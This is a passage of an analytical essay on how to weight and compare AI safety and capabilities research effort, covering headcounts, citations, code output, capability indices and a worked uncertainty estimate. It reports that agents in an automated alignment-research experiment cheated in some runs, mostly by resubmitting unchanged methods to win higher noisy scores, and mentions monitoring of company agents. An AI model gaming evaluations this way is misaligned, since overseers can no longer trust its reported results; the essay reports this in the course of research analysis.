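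Combining the weights risks counting the same quality twice, because they overlap. Companies pay senior people more, and judges may rate a professor's work highly because she is a professor. CAIS multiplied a weight for researcher type by a weight for ability. Its definitions avoid double counting in principle, since they compare ability only among researchers who are otherwise alike, but a person setting the numbers from memory could easily forget this restriction.

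### Does weighting predict better?

Stronger researchers may prefer one field, and the resulting error is the only one in a headcount that doesn't shrink as a field grows. Weighting can correct it. Suppose the average capabilities researcher is 1.65 times as productive as the average safety researcher, the gap that half a standard deviation produces when s is 1. A plain count is then wrong by a factor of 1.65. Giving capabilities researchers a weight of 2 would reduce the error to a factor of 1.2. Any weight between 1 and 2.7 improves on the plain count, and any higher weight makes the estimate worse. A weight of 5.5, like the pay ratio in the example, would be wrong by a factor of 3.3.

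A weight can be imprecise and still be useful, as long as it adjusts the count in the right direction and isn't too large. Weights based on pay in AI are probably too large. Weights based on seniority adjust the count in the wrong direction if the field with fewer senior researchers has better ones.

Weighting does not fix the other problems with headcounts. QARYs have no term for compute, so a scientist with a thousand chips counts the same as an equally able scientist with one. They also add up linearly, with no allowance for duplicated work. The time discount reflects the idea that early researchers in a topic matter more than later ones, but it depends on the date rather than on how many people already work on the topic. A professor's weight of 10 may include some credit for supervising others, but it is the same whether she has twenty students or none.

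No one seems to have shown that weighted counts of AI researchers predict later results better than unweighted ones. The CAIS analysts didn't compare their forecasts with what participants went on to do. They recommended that future assessments compare participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group.

National statistics offer little help, because statisticians use weighted hours to explain past growth rather than to forecast it. The ONS describes the accuracy of its measure as somewhat unobservable. The adjustment may matter less over the long run than in a single year. For semiconductors, BLS found that it lowered estimated growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that changes in inputs don't explain, from 2.0 to 1.9 percent a year between 2005 and 2021. The comparison doesn't show whether the adjustment makes the estimate more accurate.

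Researchers could properly test expert judgment by carrying out both *TASTE* proposals in each pair and checking whether the one that experts preferred gave better results. The proposals assume four-month projects with at least $15,000 of compute a month, so carrying out all 50 proposals in the benchmark would cost at least $3 million before salaries. Someone would then have to decide which finished project had achieved more, without knowing which one the experts preferred.

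## Weighting inputs by measured output

Another way to weight researchers is by their past results. An output-linked weight is a group's output in some past period divided by the input it used. Multiplying that weight by the group's present input gives a forecast of its output. The weights in a QARY, by contrast, come largely from judgement.

Suppose two teams work on making a model harder to manipulate. Last year Team A's 10 people raised the model's score on a test by 20 points, and Team B's 40 people raised it by another 40. That gives Team A a weight of 2 points per person and Team B a weight of 1. This year Team A has 20 people and Team B has 30. The total headcount is still 50, but the forecast gain is 70 points, up from 60 last year.

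Dividing this year's results by this year's staff understates productivity if staff numbers are growing and results take time to appear. If a project takes a year and staff numbers grow by 25 percent a year, the calculation understates productivity by a fifth. If staff numbers double every year, it understates productivity by half. So a fast-growing field will look less productive than a slow-growing one whose people are just as productive.

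Weighting inputs by measured output lets us use this year's staff lists and chip orders to forecast next year's results. A weight can also supply an estimate for a group whose output nobody has measured, if a similar group's output has been. Where output has already been measured, inputs aren't needed to estimate it. Bloom and colleagues could see how fast chips had improved without counting researchers, and they counted researchers to find out how much research effort the improvement had taken.

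This reply has limits. If inputs stay the same, the weighted forecast repeats last year's output, which can be done without a headcount. If inputs change, the forecast depends on how output responds. The total of 70 points comes from setting λ, the exponent on research effort, to 1. At λ = 0.5, Team A's doubling yields 28 points instead of 40, Team B's cut yields 35 instead of 30, and the total is 63.

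Weights also go out of date. Research productivity in chips fell by 6.8 percent a year, so a five-year-old weight would have been about 40 percent too high. A weight from a single year also reflects that year's luck. Because safety and capabilities have no common unit of progress, output-linked weights can forecast each field's speed relative to its own past but not the ratio of the two fields' speeds.

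### Papers and citations

Papers are the easiest output to collect. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) used a program to collect 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Google's Gemini model then classified each one by its title as safety, capabilities or other. The safety share rose over time at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic, which surprised Finke.

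Some of the fall may come from the method. A reader of Finke's post pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment site, which the program hadn't visited. Finke agreed to add the site in a second version.

Another reader raised the more serious problem that none of the companies publishes most of its capabilities work on language models. DeepMind publishes a lot of its other scientific work, which makes its safety share look smaller. Finke had expected successful capabilities results to be published after about six months. The reader replied that companies rarely share research that improves their most advanced models, though many still publish safety work.

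Selective publication could greatly distort measures of research output. For example, a hypothetical company has 20 safety researchers and 80 capabilities researchers, each producing one result a year, and publishes 16 of the safety results and 8 of the capabilities results. Safety makes up a fifth of its research but two thirds of its publications, so a safety researcher appears eight times as productive as a capabilities researcher when output is measured by publications. If the company publishes only 4 capabilities results instead, safety's share of publications rises to 80 percent although the research hasn't changed.

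Finke thinks the analysis's biggest fault is that it treats every publication as equal, and suggests weighting papers by their number of authors. That would help show how companies divide their staff, which was Finke's question, but it wouldn't help weight inputs by output, because the number of authors is itself an input. Dividing the number of authors by the number of researchers would mostly show how often people put their names on papers.

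Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, but they take years to accumulate. Sinatra and colleagues counted ten years of citations for each physics paper. In 2026, a ten-year count could only cover papers from 2016 or earlier, before the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, existed. Even a two-year count would weight today's researchers by work they did before AI agents wrote much of their code.

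Citation counts also depend on a field's size and growth. Suppose every paper cites 40 papers from its own field, all published two years earlier. The average paper receives 40 citations if the field's size is constant, whatever that size is, 58 if the field grows by 20 percent a year, and 78 if it grows by 40 percent. Papers in the field growing by 40 percent receive about a third more citations than those in the field growing by 20 percent only because more new papers are there to cite them. Field size matters for papers that other fields also cite. A safety method that also makes models more useful can collect thousands of citations from capabilities researchers, so its citation count may mostly reflect its value to capabilities.

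The usual correction is to divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. This works for comparing researchers within a field, but it gives every field an average of 1. Comparing safety with capabilities would then mean comparing the number of papers again.

### From lines of code to users

Code leaves a quicker and more detailed record. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling engineers' output within a year by using AI. The company measured output by merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that the team has accepted. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

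The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. He and colleagues attribute only part of the rise to AI. Their main estimate, which compares developers who use AI with colleagues in the same month, is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two more cautious methods put the average gain after adoption at 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was significant at the 5 percent level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows as people use the tools more.

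The better weight depends on the forecast. A weight of 2.09 is reasonable for predicting the same company's pull requests, because the cause of the rise doesn't matter as long as it lasts, but 1.46 or less is safer for predicting what the same tools would do at another company. Even within the company, adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

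The company had also made pull requests a target, which gave developers a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. He and colleagues found that the median pull request instead grew from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality but doesn't show what the extra code was worth.

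Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed code further towards its users. They combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with data on their use of AI tools. They compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The further along the process they measured, the smaller the gain:

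| Measure of output | Output after adopting AI tools | 1,000 developers would count as |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 17,300 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times | 2,800 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 2,500 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 1,500 |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 1,300 |

Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the figure for releases leaves out unsupervised agents because they can't release software themselves. Excluding those agents, commits rose 2.4-fold, so the contrast remains. The number of new apps also rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

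Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the steps that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces at one stage and the human effort needed at the next. If the two are weighted equally, an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only 26 percent.

AI research has stages too, including choosing an idea, coding it, running the experiment and checking that the result holds in a larger model. At Anthropic, code per engineer rose far more than the company's speed of progress, as METR estimated it. Weighting inputs by code would have been useless for forecasting that progress unless somebody already knew how little of the extra code led to better models.

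### How fast capabilities advance

Capabilities research at least has measures of the models themselves. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. This put models on one scale even if they had not been tested on any of the same benchmarks. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

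The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fixed both by choosing one benchmark as a reference. It is therefore meaningless to call one model twice as capable as another on this scale, but one year's gain can be twice the previous year's, and weighting requires only comparing gains. They also acknowledge that no single number captures a model's abilities. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images, while Gemini models did better than predicted on the images. A company that specialises could look more or less productive depending on the mix of benchmarks.

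The bigger difficulty in using an index to weight researchers is that it also rises when a company spends more on its final training runs. Algorithmic efficiency, the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, separates out some of that effect, but estimates of how fast it improves vary greatly. A widely cited estimate is that the compute needed for pretraining fell threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), put the fall at 16-fold to 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025.

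Both of MIRI's figures come from the same data. For each level of capability, the analysis found the models that had reached it with the least compute so far and drew a line through them over time. The median slope of these lines gives 16, and an average that weights the levels subjectively gives 60. Unlike the threefold estimate, the analysis includes post-training (the further training that follows pretraining). It also measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls, and matching a capability may be easier than reaching a new one. A commenter on the full post found it believable that the compute needed to reach a benchmark score falls 16-fold to 26-fold, but thought those figures were too high as a measure of algorithmic progress.

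Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates of software progress and finds that they range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, including error bars. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. Training compute is often secret and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so each estimate relies on few data points. One common assumption, that every company has equally good software at any given time, could by itself make an estimate up to nine times too high.

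A threefold fall in compute is 1.6 halvings and a 60-fold fall is 5.9. If every halving counts as the same amount of progress, the higher estimate gives capabilities researchers 3.7 times as much weight as the lower one, although the estimates themselves differ by a factor of 20. A method that overstates progress by the same proportion every year still gives a correct forecast for the field it measures.

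It is harder to know whose work produced the gains. Epoch AI describes experiments in which most of the improvement came from the Transformer and from a better balance between model size and training data. The benefit of both grows with compute, so some of this year's measured progress may come from using more chips on old ideas. Better training data probably explains much of the rest, and AI companies buy a lot of it from outside firms. Dividing the gains by the number of researchers a company has now would credit those researchers with work done by the outside firms' staff and by the people who invented the Transformer in 2017.

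### Safety scores that track capability

Safety has many benchmarks, but a higher score is often weak evidence of progress in safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected 26 chat models' scores on standard capability benchmarks and found the combination of scores that best separated the models, which accounted for about 71 percent of the variation. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on this combined score. A correlation of 100 percent would mean the rankings were identical.

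| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −67% |

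If a company judged its safety team by TruthfulQA, the team would probably get credit whenever the company trained a larger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety. Companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, so the correlation between capability and TruthfulQA scores doesn't by itself show that capability raises the scores. But the correlation was still 70 percent among base models, which haven't had the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot, so safety training is unlikely to explain most of it.

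Sycophancy presents the opposite problem. More capable models were more sycophantic, so the score could get worse from one model to the next even if a safety team did excellent work. A fair measure of the team's output would compare the same model with and without the team's work.

Later benchmarks have tried to separate safety from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures a model's accuracy separately from its honesty, meaning whether it avoids saying things it doesn't believe when under pressure. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a correlation of 87 percent) while honesty fell (−60 percent). Higher honesty scores on this test are therefore unlikely to come from more compute alone.

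Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. One, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of agents' behaviour are safe or unsafe. Answering "unsafe" every time scored 0.69, higher than five models that could tell the difference at least some of the time.

Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models in different orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, but last on recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm's main score measures how much of a harmful task the agent completes, not whether it refused. A model may therefore look safe because it is too weak to do the task, and a safety team could get credit for that weakness.

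The benchmarks test different behaviours, so Wang and colleagues don't conclude that any of them is invalid. But a safety researcher's weight would depend on the choice of benchmark. Small samples make this worse. With seven models, Wang and colleagues saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge (a correlation of −0.64), which vanished with 18 models (0.02).

### A safety result with a score

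Anthropic's experiment with automated safety researchers avoids several of these problems because it compares each model with itself before and after training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents up to 48 hours to reduce one of ten failures, such as deception, sycophancy or revealing private information, in a small model. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results.

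Each method's score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. If training raises a model from 40 to 70 percent on a benchmark, the method has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined three to five benchmarks for each failure with a geometric mean, which is lower than the average when results are uneven. Closing 80, 80 and 10 percent of three gaps gives an average of 57 percent but a geometric mean of 40, and leaving any one benchmark unimproved gives zero. They rejected methods that significantly worsened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They also tested the best methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

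Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading method for each of the ten failures also raised the score on the unseen benchmark. This matters because improvements didn't carry over to other benchmarks when the agents optimised only one.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, to propose methods for seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours per idea. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. These results might suggest an exchange rate between agents and people. At $150 an hour, a human idea cost up to $1,200, while a full run of five agents, at about $4 an hour each, cost at most $960, excluding chips.

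The conversion rate from agent runs to human ideas depends on which human result one uses. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 percent of the gap and six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20 percent, which suggests that one run is worth about four human ideas. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method did only 20 percent better than the best human idea, which suggests a rate of 1.2.

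Anthropic doesn't treat the comparison as direct, because the researchers submitted their ideas once and couldn't see results or revise. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. If 150 equally good methods each had a random error of 3 points, the highest score would typically be about 8 points too high. Some agents tried to exploit this randomness. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score.

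A score also leaves out part of the input. People had written the papers the agents read and chosen the failures and benchmarks, and none of that work appears in the agents' hours or costs. So although runs that started from a human idea did no better than runs in which the agents chose their own direction, this doesn't show that human ideas add nothing.

In a further test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours it closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version. It used a little over 2,000 training examples, which Anthropic calls roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its normal procedure. That figure compares output per training example, so it shouldn't be used to weight researchers. The early version had already received some safety training, and the agents worked only on the ten failures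 they were scored on.

Researchers choose tasks like these because they can score them. Wen, Qiu and colleagues likewise reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model with a weaker one's supervision, which also has a clear score. Much safety research has no clear score, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of it are hard for people to check, so a research programme could produce convincing results with serious errors that nobody notices.

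Weights based on scored work can mislead when applied to a whole field. Suppose 100 of 600 safety researchers study failures that have good benchmarks, and AI agents quadruple the output of those 100. If the other 500 work as before, the field has the equivalent of 900 researchers, but applying the fourfold gain to everyone gives 2,400. Even 900 may be too high if the other 500 also use agents and produce more results with unnoticed errors.

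## A worked comparison, from a headcount to a range

Glass.ai's count for Olson's column in March 2026 is a good one to work through because it has a date and a stated method. In that count, four companies had 373 safety staff among 11,000 employees, or 28.5 other employees for each person in safety.

Progress in safety and progress in capabilities have no common unit, so the calculation below assumes that a unit of research effort is equally productive in both fields. The result is a ratio of research effort, adjusted for quality, compute, crowding and waste, rather than a ratio of progress.

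### Five corrections

Each correction multiplies the ratio by a number with a middle value and an uncertainty. "Uncertain by a factor of 2" means the true value has about a two-in-three chance of lying between half and twice the middle value. That range is one standard deviation either side of the middle on a logarithmic scale.

The first correction removes people who don't do research. In "Counting the people, and now the AI agents, in each field", the ratio was about 20 after removing only sales staff and about 2 after removing everyone outside research. Both figures are extremes, so suppose they lie two standard deviations either side of a middle value of 6.3, the square root of 2 × 20. The correction is then 6.3 / 28.5, or 0.22, uncertain by a factor of 1.8. The staff count and the job postings behind it are data, but the middle value is an assumption, and it implies that about 2,360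 of the other employees, or 22 percent, do capabilities research.

The correction for quality is entirely an assumption. Nobody has measured which field has the stronger researchers (see "Weighting inputs by researcher quality"), so the middle value is 1. The uncertainty is a factor of 1.65, the gap in average output if the typical researcher in one field is half a standard deviation better and s is 1.

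The only real figure for compute is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used 6 percent of its AI research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If the rest went to capabilities, capabilities had 15.7 times the compute for 6.3 times the people, or 2.5 times as much compute per researcher. With equal weights and σ = 1, from "How compute and researchers depend on each other", this multiplies effort per researcher by the square root of 2.5, or 1.6. The low value is 1, for safety work that needs so little compute that having less doesn't reduce effort. The high value is 2.5, for effort that depends on compute alone. This calculation assumes equal weights and applies one company's figure for one week to four companies.

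News reports disagree about what a 12 percent figure from the same week measures. EconoTimes says it is the share of Anthropic's research and development compute that went to AI-driven research. Raj said it was safety's share of the compute for AI-driven research, and the earlier estimate of 3,600 safety agents relied on that reading. If EconoTimes is right, there is no basis for that estimate or for the inference that safety teams rely on agents more than other teams do. The calculation here uses only the 6 percent figure, on which the reports agree.

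The correction for crowding depends on λ, the exponent in "Work that is duplicated or abandoned". After the first three corrections, capabilities has 10 times the effort of safety. At λ = 0.75, that gives 5.6 times the progress, so the correction is 5.6/10, or 0.56. It is 0.32 at λ = 0.5 and 1 at λ = 1. All three values of λ are assumptions.

The same section covers work that comes to nothing but gives no figure for either field. If 60 percent of safety effort and 40 percent of capabilities effort led to something useful, the correction would be 0.67. If the shares were reversed, it would be 1.5. Secrecy probably wastes more effort in capabilities, but clear scores let capabilities researchers drop failures sooner, so the middle value is 1.

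| Correction | Low | Middle | High | Ratio so far | Squared uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published count | | | | 28.5 | |
| Research staff only | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 6.3 | 0.35 |
| Quality | 0.61 | 1 | 1.65 | 6.3 | 0.25 |
| Compute per researcher | 1.0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 10 | 0.22 |
| Parallel effort | 0.32 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 0.35 |
| Work that comes to nothing | 0.67 | 1 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 0.16 |
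| Total | | | | 5.6 | 1.33 |

### How the errors combine

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The natural logarithm of 28.5 is 3.35, and the logarithms of the five middle values are −1.51, 0, 0.47, −0.58 and 0. The six logarithms add up to 1.73, and e^1.73 is 5.6.

An overestimate in one correction often offsets an underestimate in another, so the total uncertainty is less than the sum of the separate uncertainties. If the errors are independent, their squares add. Suppose four corrections are each uncertain by a factor of 2. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the total uncertainty in logarithms is √(4 × 0.69²), or 1.39. Since e^1.39 is 4, the result is uncertain by a factor of 4 at one standard deviation and 16 at two.

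The last column of the table applies the same rule. For research staff, the logarithm of 1.8 is 0.59, and its square is 0.35. The five squares add up to 1.33, whose square root is 1.15, so the result is uncertain by a factor of e^1.15, or 3.2. Within one standard deviation, the ratio of adjusted capabilities effort to adjusted safety effort is between 1.8 and 18. Within two, the factor is 10 and the ratio is between 0.6 and 56.

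Multiplying all the low values gives 0.4, and multiplying all the high values gives 70. That range is far too wide for one standard deviation, because its endpoints require every error to fall on the same side.

Errors sometimes fall on the same side for a common reason. For two errors a and b with correlation r, the squared total is a² + b² + 2rab. If four errors of a factor of 2 are perfectly correlated, the total is a factor of 16 at one standard deviation and 256 at two. If the correlation between each pair is 0.5, the total at one standard deviation is a factor of about 9.

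Quality and wasted work are probably correlated, since a field with stronger researchers should choose fewer hopeless projects. A perfect correlation would raise the total uncertainty from 3.2 to 3.7. Errors in staff and compute partly cancel. If capabilities has more researchers than the calculation assumes, the same chips are spread across more people. With equal weights on staff and compute, doubling the number of researchers then adds only 41 percent to effort. Allowing for this lowers the total uncertainty from 3.2 to 2.8.

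λ needs separate treatment because it is a power. It shrinks the errors that come before it, and it moves a ratio towards 1 without ever taking it past 1. The simple sum ignores this, so its lower limit of 0.6 is too low. Multiplying the earlier uncertainties by 0.75 before squaring them brings the total down from 3.2 to 2.7. These adjustments are small compared with how little anyone knows about the individual corrections, so "roughly a factor of 3" is as precise as the answer deserves to be.

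### What moves the answer most

Removing people who don't do research changes the ratio from 28.5 to 6.3, a factor of 4.5. None of the other middle values changes it by as much as a factor of 2. But a perfect staff list would reduce the total uncertainty only from 3.2 to 2.7, and knowing λ exactly would reduce it just as much. The companies could publish their staff lists now, but nobody has a good way to measure λ.

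The range also leaves out disagreement about what counts as safety. OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring adds about 20 percent to its compute (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Suppose a company gives safety research 6 units of compute out of every 100, as Anthropic did, and then spends another 20 units on monitoring. Counting monitoring as safety lowers the ratio of capabilities compute to safety compute from 15.7 to 3.6, and the final answer from 5.6 to 3.2.

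Monitoring protects a company from its own agents, but running a monitor isn't research, just as running a chatbot isn't. It's therefore better to leave monitoring out of a comparison of research. Someone who disagrees can redo the sum with their own definition, but averaging the two totals would give a figure that fits neither definition.

### One laboratory over a year

Many of these errors cancel in a comparison of one laboratory across years. If a company's safety researchers are 20 percent weaker than its capabilities researchers in both years, the gap affects both ratios equally and doesn't alter the percentage change between them.

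Suppose a laboratory has 2,000 capabilities researchers and 200 safety researchers in one year, and 3,600 and 240 in the next. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers rises from 10 to 15, a factor of 1.5. At λ = 0.75, the ratio of adjusted effort rises by a factor of 1.36. The uncertainties below are guesses at how much uncertainty remains after the rest cancels in the ratio.

| Correction | What can still change | Uncertain by a factor of | Squared uncertainty |
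|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff only | The work behind the job titles | 1.15 | 0.02 |
| Quality | Who joins and who leaves | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| Compute per researcher | Each field's share of the chips | 1.2 | 0.03 |
| AI agents | How much help each field gets | 1.3 | 0.07 |
| Parallel effort | λ, applied to a rise of 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| Work that comes to nothing | How many projects fail in each year | 1.1 | 0.01 |
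| Total | | 1.5 | 0.15 |

The total uncertainty is a factor of 1.5, less than half of the 3.2 for the four companies. The ratio then changes by a factor of between 0.9 and 2.0, so a 50 percent rise in the headcount ratio is only weak evidence that the balance moved towards capabilities. A threefold rise would be much stronger evidence, because λ can shrink a rise but can't reverse it, and the other five corrections together are uncertain by a factor of only 2.1 at two standard deviations.

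AI agents account for almost half of the squared uncertainty. The first calculation included agents only through the compute they use, but their contribution can change more in a single year than any other factor. Claude models wrote 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to Mint's summary of the company's prospectus. Revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million to $6.6 million in a year. Revenue doesn't measure research, but an increase that large is a reason not to treat an employee in 2025 and an employee in 2026 as the same unit.

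Agents cancel out of the ratio only if they help both fields equally, which they won't if clear scores are more common in capabilities work than in safety work. A laboratory could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how much agent compute each field uses.

### Reporting a comparison

Anyone publishing a ratio could prevent most of these problems in five steps:

1. Define safety and capabilities, and say how the count treats interpretability, training on human feedback, security and monitoring.
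2. Date the figures. Anthropic's 6 percent covers eight days in July, and Anthropic expects its figures to shift if companies coordinate to slow development.
3. Show people and compute separately, and state what each is a share of. A reader who disagrees about σ can then combine them differently.
4. Give a range, and say which corrections rest on data.
5. Name in advance a result that would show whether the estimate was any good, and check it later.

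In March 2026, on Glass.ai's broad definition, 373 people at the four companies worked on safety and perhaps 1,300 to 4,200 worked on capabilities research. In one week of July, Anthropic used 6 percent of its research and development compute for safety. If that share is typical of the four companies, adjusted effort on capabilities was between 2 and 18 times that on safety.

The later check has to treat each field separately because the fields have no common unit of progress. If safety effort doubles in a year and λ = 0.75, safety progress should be about 1.7 times as fast, on a measure such as the share of planted sabotage attempts caught. If progress doesn't speed up at all, the count leaves out something important, such as a shortage of chips or supervisors. One year's result could be luck, so the check needs several years of results. Outsiders may soon be able to do more of this checking,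 because Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access to its internal data, and monitor figures such as its compute allocation.

Several signs suggest that a published comparison has skipped a step:

- It compares safety researchers with all employees, including the sales staff.
- It calls one field "ten times as fast" when it has measured only people or money.
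- It gives a percentage of "compute" without saying which compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running models for customers. A fifth of the first is about $0.8 billion, and a fifth of both together is about $1.4 billion.
- It applies one company's share, or one week's, to the whole industry.
- It compares two years but changed its search method or its definition in between.
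- It gives a single number to two or three significant figures, with no range.

### When a plain count is enough

A plain count can show which field gets more effort when the gap is very large. In the worked comparison, two standard deviations are a factor of 10, so a corrected ratio above 10 leaves little doubt. With the same middle values, a company would need about 60 other employees for each safety worker to reach that ratio. A count of zero leaves even less doubt. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of seven experts grades AI companies, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. A company with no safety team does very little safety research whatever the value of λ, although it can still use methods that others have published.

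Even a huge gap in staff is a poor guide to the value of a small group's work. About a dozen people did most of DeepMind's work on protein folding, which earned the company's chief executive a share of a Nobel Prize. DeepMind has about 4,000 employees, according to Mint.

Trends are also informative if the definition stays fixed. In a later edition of its winter 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute kept 35 of the indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C between the two editions. Because reviewers choose their own weights, part of the fall may come from the new indicators rather than a change at OpenAI. Scoring the 35 shared indicators separately would show how much. Similarly, a company that changes its definition of safety work should publish staff counts under both the old and new definitions for at least a year.

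The third use of input counts is to check promises about staff or compute. The count doesn't need to be converted into progress, because the promise is about the input. A record of the chips that OpenAI's Superalignment team received would have shown whether the company kept its pledge, whatever the team discovered.

The exact wording of a promise matters, though. Olson's column describes the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power and omits that it covered only compute already secured. A company could also claim to meet such a pledge by counting the 20 percent that monitoring adds to its compute, even though none of that compute would go to research. Public statements are a poor substitute for the records. The Future of Life Institute calls stated commitments an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice, and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened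 or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally.
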